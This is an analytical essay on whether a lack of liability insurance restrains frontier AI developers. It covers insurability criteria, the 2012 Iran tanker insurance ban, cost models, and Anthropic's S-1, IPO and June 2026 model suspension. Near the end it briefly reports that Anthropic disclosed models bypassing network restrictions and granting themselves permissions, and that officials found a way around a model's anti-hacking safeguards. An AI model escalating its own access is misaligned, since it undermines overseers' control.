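# Does a Lack of Insurance Hold Back Frontier AI Development?

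## How a lack of insurance could stop a company, and how to tell

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build large AI models, were considering using investors' money to pay multibillion-dollar legal claims. Insurers would not sell them nearly enough cover, according to Dey (2025), who summarised the story for Reuters. Does that shortage limit what such companies build or release?

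The relevant companies are the frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable general AI models, including Google and Meta. Restraint here means that a developer does not build or release something it would have built or released if insurance had been available. The definition is narrow because a looser one would count too many cases. It excludes a developer that holds back a model because the model is dangerous and would have done so even with full insurance.

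*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity without insurance is effectively forbidden. Economists who study liability have described nearly the opposite effect, in which a company that could never pay for the harm it might do has too little to lose and goes ahead when it shouldn't. Both effects can occur, for losses of different sizes.

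### What insurance does, and why insurers refuse

Liability insurance covers what a company owes to people it has harmed, and often its legal costs. The company pays a premium, and the insurer pays claims up to the policy limit. If a company with a $300 million limit owes $900 million, it has to pay the other $600 million itself.

Large companies combine policies from many insurers to get more cover. Capacity, the amount of cover that insurers together are willing to sell for a risk, limits the total. Capacity for familiar risks is large, and CSIS notes that a single big company can buy billions of dollars of property or marine cargo cover. But Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry doesn't have enough capacity for model developers. Part of any capacity comes from reinsurance, which insurers buy to pass on some of their own risk, so a local insurer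 may depend on reinsurers in another country.

A company that cannot buy insurance, or chooses not to, can self-insure, which means paying losses from its own money. Some companies do this through a captive, an insurance company that they own and fund to pay future claims. A captive keeps that money separate from the payroll and can buy reinsurance for some of the risk. The company still bears any loss that isn't reinsured. CSIS calls a captive a "balance sheet partition", which seems right.

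Insurers can promise far more than they hold in cash because most customers never claim. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims, or $10 million, and $20 million on hand would cover every claim in more than 99 years out of 100. If the accidents instead had one shared cause, such as a flaw in an AI model that all the customers use, the chance of a loss would still be 1% and the expected bill still $10 million, but the insurer would owe $1 billion in the year it happened. Insurers of AI users worry about this. The developers themselves are hard to insure because there are too few of them for many small premiums to cover one enormous claim.

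Insurers have a standard checklist for such problems, the nine criteria of insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*. They wrote it for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

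| Criterion | What an insurer needs | What Jia and colleagues found for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Accidents that follow no hidden system | Hard to judge while nobody validates the systems thoroughly |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can survive | Failures in health care or finance could threaten insurers' solvency |
| Average loss | A moderate sum per accident | Often high, through fines and reputational damage |
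| Loss frequency | Enough past losses to estimate from | Little data now, enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | A fair view of what the customer is doing | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage the risk |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that buyers can afford | Uncertainty adds to the price and squeezes small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Limits high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
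| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased output may clash with social norms |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law on what insurers may cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are all still changing |

CSIS relies on this assessment but reports its results inconsistently. One of the CSIS paper's key judgments lists maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry as failed criteria and the other six as at risk. The paper's detailed discussion replaces loss frequency with average loss among the failures, and describes five of the remaining criteria as under strain and one as in good order. The Geneva Association's own material supports the detailed version. In a short summary of the report, Jia and colleagues name maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the problems that stand out.

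AI losses vary too widely for an actuary to calculate a useful average. The CSIS figures range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which was over copyright rather than false content. Information asymmetry creates two more problems. Customers with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy insurance (adverse selection), and customers may take less care once they are insured (moral hazard). An insurer that can't see inside the customer's business can't price either effect.

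Jia and colleagues call the checklist's ratings "inherently subjective", and the ratings cover the risks of businesses that use generative AI, with developers appearing only as suppliers who might face product claims. A frontier developer seems to fare worse on the maximum-loss criterion than any ordinary user. The ratings may also change with time. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits, and CSIS estimates that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature. According to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), an explainer from Tufts University, insurers are cautious about large AI losses for much the same reasons they were once cautious about cyber losses. They have no reliable data to predict from, and they fear that costs could be exceedingly high.

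### Four ways a missing policy can stop an activity

A lack of insurance stops a company most directly when the law requires coverage and no insurer will sell it. The activity then has to stop, whatever the people doing it think of the danger. Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. For AI developers, such a rule is so far only a proposal. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep-learning researcher, has called on governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, as they do for nuclear power.

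Business partners can require insurance even when no law does. Banks write insurance clauses into loans, and CSIS says business customers routinely turn away suppliers who cannot prove they carry the relevant policies. Ports also turn away ships that cannot prove they are insured.

Investors and directors can also refuse. Investors who funded computers and staff may not want their money to go to claimants, and they can say so before the next funding round. Directors can be sued personally over the decisions they make for the company. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers that liability, and a director who cannot get it may vote against a risky release or resign.

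In the last way, the company decides on its own that it does not want to bear the possible loss. This depends on a calculation that can go either way, as the worked examples below show.

### The tankers that lost their cover in 2012

Iran's oil trade shows what happens when business partners insist on insurance. Shipowners insure one another against spills, collisions and injuries through mutual associations called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, and nearly all major oil terminals require this cover before a tanker may dock. European insurers covered about 95% of the world's tankers, according to the US Energy Information Administration. From July 1, 2012, the European Union barred them from covering ships that carried Iranian oil, as part of its sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme.

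The ban also affected trade outside Europe. A shipowner based outside the EU could still lawfully carry Iranian crude to a buyer in Asia, but West P&I's *Iran Sanctions*, a notice to its members, warned that even these voyages would trigger the exclusion in the club's cover. It advised owners to look for other insurers or a state guarantee, and UK P&I Club (2012) gave its members the same advice. These owners lost insurance for voyages that remained legal, so the case is close to an experiment that removes only the insurance.

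Replacing the insurance was hard. Japan's main club did not fall under the sanctions, but it relied on reinsurance that the clubs placed largely in London, according to Claims Journal's *Top Japan Insurer to Cut Coverage for Ships in Iran* (2012). Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the Japanese club would be able to offer at most $8 million a tanker, down from $1 billion. In Insurance Journal's *China P&I Club to Stop Indemnity Coverage for Tankers with Iran Oil* (2012), a Chinese industry official said of the capacity problem, "No single insurance company can handle that."

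South Korea, usually the fourth-largest buyer of Iranian crude, announced in June that shipments would stop from July 1 because of the insurance ban, according to the news agency Trend. Official data still showed imports in July, but a refining source in Business Insurance's *South Korea imports Iran oil in July despite EU insurance sanctions* suggested that some of that oil had arrived earlier and waited for customs clearance. Customs figures in Al Bawaba's *More trouble for Iran* (2012) show that South Korea bought none in August. Tehran then offered up to $1 billion of cover on Iranian ships delivering to South Korea. By early October one refiner had a cargo in port and another had a cargo loaded, both under Iranian insurance, and Trade Arabia's *S Korea resumes oil imports from Iran* (2012) reported that the country was back at its full contracted volume of 200,000 barrels a day.

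Other buyers found other substitutes. Japan's parliament approved state guarantees for tanker insurance of up to $7.6 billion (Oil & Gas Journal, *Iran's oil exports*). By August, Iran's total exports were rising again as China, Turkey, Japan and others resumed or increased their purchases (PBS, 2012).

Lack of insurance was one of several causes of the fall in Iran's oil exports, which CSIS says "plummeted" for want of it. Exports in 2012 were the lowest since 1986, and estimated revenue fell from $95 billion to $69 billion, according to EIA's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013). EU countries had bought about a quarter of Iran's exports and were giving them up anyway, and the main Asian buyers had promised Washington to buy less in return for exemptions from American financial sanctions. The insurance ban explains the South Korean gap, which opened when cover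 disappeared and closed when new cover arrived, better than it explains the overall fall.

Even in this case, port rules were not the only possible reason for ships to stay away. InsureReinsure, a legal news site on insurance, expected owners to avoid Iranian ports for fear of a huge uninsured claim, and nothing in the episode separates that fear from the terminals' demand for papers. By November the trade had resumed, but the replacement cover was worse and left more of the risk with the public. *Iran Oil Liability Fears Grow as Insurance Ban Bites* (Saul and Neligan, 2012) reported that shipowners had turned to new, untested insurers and that governments might have to pay for an oil spill.

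Nobody checks whether a developer has insurance before a model goes online. The closest thing to such a check would be a contract with a lender or large customer that requires insurance.

### When nobody demands cover

Suppose no law, lender or director requires a company to buy insurance, and the company weighs only expected cost, which is the chance of each loss multiplied by its size. Large companies come closer to this way of deciding than people do, because they can spread risk over many activities. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) treats them as typically risk-neutral in this sense, and attributes their insurance purchases partly to the services that come with a policy, such as claims handling and advice on preventing losses.

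Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion loss. To pay for that loss, the company would have to sell assets in a hurry, borrow at bad rates and drop other projects. If this distress cost it another $20 billion, the expected cost of going without insurance would be 1% of $70 billion, or $0.7 billion. An insurer that adds a 30% markup to the expected loss of $0.5 billion would charge $0.65 billion, and its payout would spare the company the distress.

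If insurance is available, the company goes ahead with every project worth more than $0.65 billion to it. If it isn't available, that threshold rises to $0.7 billion, so a lack of insurance stops only projects worth between $0.65 billion and $0.7 billion.

Missing cover stops only a narrow range of projects in this example, and the width of that range depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Let *p* be the probability, *L* the loss, *D* the distress cost and *m* the markup. Going without insurance has an expected cost of *p*(*L* + *D*), while cover costs *pL*(1 + *m*). The company therefore wants cover only if *D* is greater than *mL*. Here *D* is $20 billion and *mL* is $15 billion, so the range of projects that missing cover stops has a width of *p*(*D* − *mL*), or $0.05 billion. If the distress cost were $40 billion, the range would widen to $0.25 billion. If the markup were 50% instead,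 the range would disappear, because the company would refuse the policy.

If the same company faced the same 1% chance of a $500 billion loss, it could still lose only its $100 billion, so going without insurance would cost it $1 billion on average. Full cover, even with no markup, would cost 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. The company would therefore go ahead uninsured with a project worth $3 billion to it before either cost, but would drop the project if the law required full cover.

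Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof because it owes, or could come to owe, more than it has. Other people bear the rest of the loss. The project's expected harm is $5 billion, of which the company bears $1 billion and the victims, or the taxpayers who help them, bear $4 billion. Counting everyone, the project loses $2 billion, but it still looks profitable to the company's directors. Once the possible loss exceeds the company's assets, a bigger loss doesn't raise the company's own expected cost, but it does raise the fair premium.

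Putting insurance on sale would not, by itself, change that decision, since the company would have to pay $5 billion to get rid of a $1 billion worry. Compulsion changes it. But a legislature can sensibly make cover compulsory only if somebody sells it; otherwise the rule amounts to a ban, and lawmakers who don't want a ban will leave the rule out. Missing cover can in this way loosen restraint. (A government promise to pay losses above a set amount changes the sums again, as the section on backstop proposals works out.)

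A company without insurance also has no insurer monitoring it. Trout lists ways insurers can limit losses, which include charging riskier customers more, monitoring them, making cover conditional on safety practices, and turning them away. But insurance also creates moral hazard, which grows with the policy limit. Trout says it is undisputed that insurers sometimes reduce harm on balance, but legal scholars have long disagreed about how often. In some cases insurers have enforced safety codes, and in others they have underpriced risk to win customers. Trout thinks frontier AI is a promising area for insurers to do good, provided that lawmakers carefully design an insurance requirement for catastrophic losses and do not let a company satisfy it with a pure captive. A captive that holds only the company's own money leaves the company just as judgment-proof as before. Trout works for a firm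 that insures AI risks, so readers may want to discount this enthusiasm a little, though the firm did not fund the research.

Real companies also differ from these examples because founders may dread causing a disaster for non-financial reasons, and they may be optimistic enough to underestimate the risk. Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions in young industries. Either trait can affect a company's decisions more than the price of insurance does.

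### What would count as evidence

Restraint is hard to observe because it consists of things that did not happen. A developer may say that it will not proceed without insurance. South Korea made a similar announcement in June 2012, and customs figures later matched it. Statements without such evidence deserve less weight, because a company that hopes the government will share its losses has an incentive to say it can't go on alone. A company competing for investors may prefer not to mention insurance at all.

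A contract or law that requires insurance is better evidence in one respect, since anyone who obtains the text can read it. It shows that somebody could stop the activity, but not that they did, because lenders grant waivers and customers accept substitutes, as the South Korean refiners did with Iranian insurance.

Timing is better evidence. If a project stalls when cover disappears and restarts when it returns, and nothing else important changes in between, insurance is the likely cause. But other important things usually change too. Insurers withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026, and CSIS counted the withdrawal as a major factor in keeping ships out, but Iranian missiles, drones and mines were also keeping them out.

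Comparing richer and poorer developers is a further test, because the two worked examples imply opposite results. With the $50 billion loss and a project worth $0.68 billion, the company with $100 billion drops the project for lack of insurance. A company with $1 trillion could pay the same loss without distress, so its expected cost is only $0.5 billion and it proceeds. In this range, a lack of insurance should make poorer developers more cautious than richer ones. With the $500 billion loss and a project worth $3 billion, the company with $100 billion proceeds. The company with $1 trillion would have to pay in full, so its expected cost is at least $5 billion and it drops the project. Richer developers also tend to have other products and a longer-established name to protect, which could make them cautious for reasons unrelated to insurance.

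## OpenAI and Anthropic: paying large claims from their own funds

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's insurance comes from unnamed sources in the Financial Times. In October 2025, people familiar with the policy told the newspaper that OpenAI had worked with Aon to secure up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person said the amount was significantly lower. According to Dey, they all agreed that the cover was far less than OpenAI would need for a series of multibillion-dollar claims.

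OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. It had discussed creating a captive, but it isn't clear whether it went on to do so. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Aon did not immediately respond to its requests for comment.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon said on the record that insurers lack the capacity to cover model developers. His firm was arranging OpenAI's insurance, so he was well placed to know. But he was speaking about the industry in general, and his remark doesn't confirm the $300 million figure.

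The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had secured about $300 million, without mentioning that the figure was disputed. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentioned the dispute but called Aon an insurer. Aon is a broker, so the money would have to come from insurers it persuaded to provide cover. The Decoder also repeated the newspaper's explanation that insurers were reluctant because they feared "nuclear verdicts", meaning unprecedented damage awards against young technology firms.

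The Financial Times' claim that Anthropic was partly using its own funds to cover potential settlements came from a single unnamed source, but it has held up. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic itself had disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully pay for.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

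A group of authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement on behalf of a wider class, and a federal judge in California gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It is not clear how much of the settlement the insurers paid.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equaled nearly 5% of the $32 billion it had raised from investors by October 2025, according to Semafor. A year later, the same amount equaled about eight days of the company's revenue.

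The settlement did not visibly hurt Anthropic's fundraising. Hindustan Times (2026) put the company's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026 and at around $965 billion in May, when it raised another $65 billion. By June 30 it had raised $141.1 billion in total. If that total is comparable with Semafor's count, more than three quarters of the money arrived after the settlement.

Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica* reported that it released two more frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the week of November 9. The only interruption was in June, when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, then restored it after reworking their safeguards.

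The settlement is decent evidence that a frontier developer can absorb a $1.5 billion loss, covering most or perhaps only part of it without insurers, and carry on. It is poor evidence about whether the same developer would hold back a model for fear of a future loss, because Anthropic had already used the books when their authors sued. No decision about a future model could reduce that liability, so the company could only fight or pay.

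The bill may well have made Anthropic more careful about where it gets its training data. But that would be ordinary deterrence by the courts, and would count as restraint in the sense used here only if Anthropic would have been less careful had an insurer paid.

Some of the newer lawsuits concern more recent conduct. The family of a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT is suing OpenAI. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Developers can still decide against building such models, and if the courts took these claims seriously, the lack of insurance would start to affect that decision.

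### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. The filing is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the 93 pages of risks take up more than a quarter of it.

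Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The National Law Review, which quotes the warning, reports that Anthropic also said it might be unable to get cover for certain AI liabilities on commercially reasonable terms, "or at all". The company acknowledged that its existing policies might not be enough to cover harm from people misusing its models, from the models' own behaviour or from their use in high-risk settings.

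Sellers identified two further disclosures that widen the gap. Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay other parties' losses without limit, and it has received an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator.

The S-1 is better evidence than the 2025 story in one way, because a named company made the statement in a document where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits. It is still limited evidence. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Doing so helps protect them, since a shareholder who was warned about a loss will find it harder to sue over it. The wording is also hedged ("potentially", "may"), and the company warns shareholders about their money but doesn't promise to hold anything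 back.

In a sceptical close reading of the filing, the newsletter thezvi argues that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. It says Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better models, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. This is one reader's interpretation, and the writer also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If the reading is roughly right, though, fear of falling behind probably affects Anthropic's pace much more than the price or lack of insurance.

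### What Anthropic has and what it owes

Anthropic could pay a large claim. On September 30, 2026, it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), against debts of only $6.2 billion. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. It was close to breaking even on operations, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. (The headline net loss of $104 billion mostly reflects a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares, and it used up almost no cash.)

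But Anthropic has also signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts.

Anthropic has nearly twice the cash it needs for the coming year's commitments, but less than a sixth of what it needs for all of them. The rest has to come from future revenue and investors. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, described most of the cloud agreements as noncancelable and reported that Anthropic must spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

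These commitments affect the insurance question in two opposite ways. First, they increase the financial distress that an uninsured loss would cause, which makes a company more reluctant to proceed without cover. Suppose one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster that drove away half the company's customers. Revenue would fall but the computing bills would not, and a legal claim that had looked affordable might force Anthropic to borrow at ruinous interest rates.

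They also make the company judgment-proof at a lower level of loss, which weakens its financial incentive to be careful. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers would generally compete with the victims for the same assets. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the disaster. Amazon and Google might also be lenient creditors, since both own large stakes in Anthropic and would want it to survive.

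### Investors bought the shares anyway

The Financial Times story left open whether investors would accept paying claims. By November 2026, there was a partial answer for Anthropic.

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough that it sold about 980 million at $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. Technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, opening at $111.50.

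Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, by a group of insurance lawyers, cites reports that investors ordered six times as many shares as were available. That number probably overstates demand, because investors who expect to get only part of an order tend to ask for more than they want. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors.

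Anthropic may not have received all of the $81.3 billion, because the S-1 allowed existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares in the offering and keep the proceeds. Including the private purchase, Anthropic could have raised up to about $107 billion before fees, or somewhat more if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Added to the September cash, that would make roughly $239 billion.

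What the sale shows is that investors did not refuse to fund Anthropic for want of insurance. They had the warning in writing, they could have stayed away, and they paid more than the company had first asked. (The technology companies' $26 billion is weaker evidence than the rest, since several of them sell Anthropic the chips and computing that the money will pay for.)

The sale cannot show that investors think a catastrophe is unlikely or consider the company adequately prepared for one, because limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they put in. If someone buys one share at $83 and believes there is a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company, that belief should reduce the share's value to them by 83 cents, whether the victims lose $2 trillion or $20 trillion. An observer therefore can't tell from the share price which of those losses the buyer had in mind.

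The price carries almost no information about the very worst outcomes. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor who fully believed him would have no reason to prefer a different investment, because nothing else would hold its value either. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

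Buyers also got very little say in what the company does next. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects against those of shareholders. The board could therefore be more cautious than shareholders would like for reasons unrelated to insurance, so restraint at Anthropic would not be enough to show that a lack of insurance was holding it back.

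There is no comparable test for OpenAI yet. Its president, Greg Brockman, answered "I think so" in November when asked whether the company would be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). By December 1, the IPO was expected in the first half of 2027. OpenAI appears not to have published a prospectus, so estimates of its insurance cover still rely on the disputed figure from 2025.

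OpenAI has had a harder time raising money lately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that it was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from a plan in September for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, after investor interest fell short. Moran describes investors becoming warier of AI companies in general because of their infrastructure spending and the returns on it, which seems a likelier cause than a lack of insurance. Insurance is probably not to blame because Anthropic's investors faced much the same gap in cover that autumn and bought eagerly.

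### Possible claims against the developers' assets

Insurers that specialise in AI risk say the largest developers are accumulating potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars, if not hundreds of billions, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026 reprinted by Hindustan Times. Insurers have an interest in large estimates, and nobody has published the calculation. But there are real reasons for concern, since AI agents have hacked into websites and plaintiffs accuse chatbots of encouraging suicides and murders. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, largely shields web portals and social media companies from liability for what users post, but it may protect AI developers less well because their systems help to create the content.

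The table compares three claim sizes with the upper figure for OpenAI's insurance cover and with Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in September 2026. It uses figures from both companies because OpenAI's current cash and Anthropic's policy limits are not public. It also generously assumes that the policy would pay out in full.

| Size of claim | Share that $300 million of cover would pay | Share of Anthropic's $132 billion it would use up |
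|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (the copyright settlement) | 20% | About 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.6% | About 38% |
| $500 billion | 0.06% | About 380% |

Insurance of this size would help Anthropic with a claim like the copyright settlement, but the company can manage without it. Anthropic could probably survive a $50 billion claim, particularly with the proceeds of the share sale, but it would have to give up some of the computing it has promised to buy or quickly find new investors. If a lack of insurance causes restraint anywhere, it should be for losses of about $50 billion.

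A $500 billion claim would exceed Anthropic's cash, even after the share sale. The company's market value was about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, but that is an estimate of future profits rather than money it can spend, and the disaster that produced the claim would also sharply lower it. Anthropic could sell new shares to pay victims only if people still wanted to buy them afterwards.

OpenAI had raised about $60 billion by October 2025 and has presumably spent much of it. Even if it had kept all of it, a $50 billion claim would have taken most of the money.

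Google and Meta are in a different position because they were large, profitable companies before they built frontier models. At Anthropic's offer price, Google's stake in the company was worth more than $100 billion. In early November Meta sold $15 billion of bonds to pay for its AI expansion, ten times the cost of Anthropic's settlement. Neither Google nor Meta would need an insurer's help with a $1.5 billion claim, and a $50 billion claim would hurt them less than it would hurt OpenAI.

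Based on the earlier comparison of richer and poorer developers, a lack of insurance should affect Google and Meta least for claims in the tens of billions, but claims in the hundreds of billions should worry them most. However, their assets depend on AI more than they appear to. An accident that frightened the public about AI in general would reduce the value of Google's stake in Anthropic just when Google might want to sell it.

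### Developers who would buy more cover if they could

George Lewin-Smith runs Testudo, a British company that insures AI risks. He told the Journal that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Lewin-Smith would like to sell that cover, so he may be somewhat optimistic about his customers. Still, his claim fits the earlier worked examples, since a frontier developer could pay for a loss of billions of dollars but would suffer from it. Those examples also imply that developers would not pay the full price of insuring a $500 billion catastrophe, and he did not claim that they would.

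His remark suggests that developers care about insurance. If they would pay for it, going without it is a disadvantage that could in principle affect their decisions. But there is much clearer evidence that developers want insurance than that they have held back a model for lack of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also want insurance for reasons that have little to do with the payout. The Journal reports that the major AI companies buy specialty policies partly to reassure regulators and investors. Even a policy with a low limit shows that an outsider has examined the risk and will put money behind its assessment. Insurers often base these policies on simulated tests of how often a model makes mistakes, which amounts to an informal audit. A developer that couldn't get such a policy would lose a useful credential. Anthropic's share sale suggests that investors will buy shares in a developer with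 little more insurance than that.

The coverage limits that insurers offer are far smaller than the possible claims. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays at most $50 million. A developer would need thirty policies of that size to cover Anthropic's copyright settlement, assuming they covered copyright claims. The major developers also have standard corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, but brokers worry that AI claims could exceed the limits.

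The terms of AI policies may be a bigger problem for a frontier developer than the coverage limits. Insurance lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law found that some policies pay only if the customer has told the insurer which model it uses and for what, and has kept to that purpose. Other policies leave out any system whose workings the customer can't explain. Anthropic concedes in its S-1 that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", and discloses that models have bypassed network restrictions and given themselves permissions they did not have. A policy that pays only when a model sticks to its declared purpose would exclude much of the danger from frontier models.

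The supply of coverage may improve. Nick Studer, who heads the insurance brokerage arm of the professional services firm Marsh, told the Journal that there is too little capacity for every aspect of the risk from the AI boom, but "that is changing." Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to sell this kind of insurance, with backing from the Lloyd's of London marketplace. Startups like his will probably raise the limits for ordinary business customers well before they can offer a frontier developer billions of dollars in coverage.

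### Directors' and officers' insurance

Executives and directors are more exposed than shareholders in one respect, because a lawsuit can reach their personal savings. An insurer's threat to withdraw their directors and officers (D&O) cover might influence a board that would tolerate a gap in the company's own cover.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested how this might happen. The industry has a voluntary agreement on safety controls, which is not legally binding. In a social media post that the Journal described, Sacks said an insurer could in some circumstances deny D&O cover because of a safety issue reported internally under the agreement. Presumably the insurer would argue that the executives knew about the danger and went ahead. An executive who had read such a report and expected that argument would think harder about approving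 the release.

The threat seems plausible but limited, because companies normally reimburse their directors for the cost of lawsuits, and Anthropic has enough cash to reimburse them for a great deal. D&O insurance matters most when the company is insolvent or the law bars it from paying. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally does not let a company reimburse directors for damages they owe to the company itself, which they might owe if shareholders sued on its behalf because the directors ignored a known danger. A catastrophe could both make Anthropic insolvent and lead to such a suit.

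If executives can lose their insurance because of a written safety report, some will prefer that no one write it. An insurer would have to reward companies for finding problems, as well as punish them for ignoring those problems, to avoid discouraging them from looking.

According to Sellers, Anthropic has disclosed rising D&O insurance costs, which shows that it can still buy the cover. AI may not be the main cause of the increase, since directors of listed companies face lawsuits from public shareholders, which alone usually makes their insurance cost more. A director who resigned because an insurer would not renew, or a board that delayed a release until an insurer renewed, would be better evidence of restraint than this disclosure or the possibility Sacks described.

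## What halted AI training and releases in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, publicly citing safety, security and, in one case, a government order. Neither company appears to have named insurance as a reason. That doesn't rule it out, because a company that stopped for lack of cover might not want to admit it.

### The government order in June

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the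 order. It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which limit its use for hacking. The company thought the finding was minor and complained that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases by frontier developers.

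The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the controls on June 30, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 came back on July 1, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

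No insurance policy would have excused Anthropic from the order, so the suspension is not direct evidence about the effect of insurance. Limited insurance did not prevent the release of Fable 5, however. Anthropic released the model to hundreds of millions of people while expecting that someone would eventually find a general way around the safeguards, and it wanted to put the model back on sale as soon as it could. Four months later, it conceded in its S-1 that its insurance might not cover harm from misuse.

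Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but in June Anthropic gave the version with fewer safeguards to a much smaller group of customers. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, called the public release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An insurer would probably have approved, but Anthropic said the safeguards were meant to prevent misuse.

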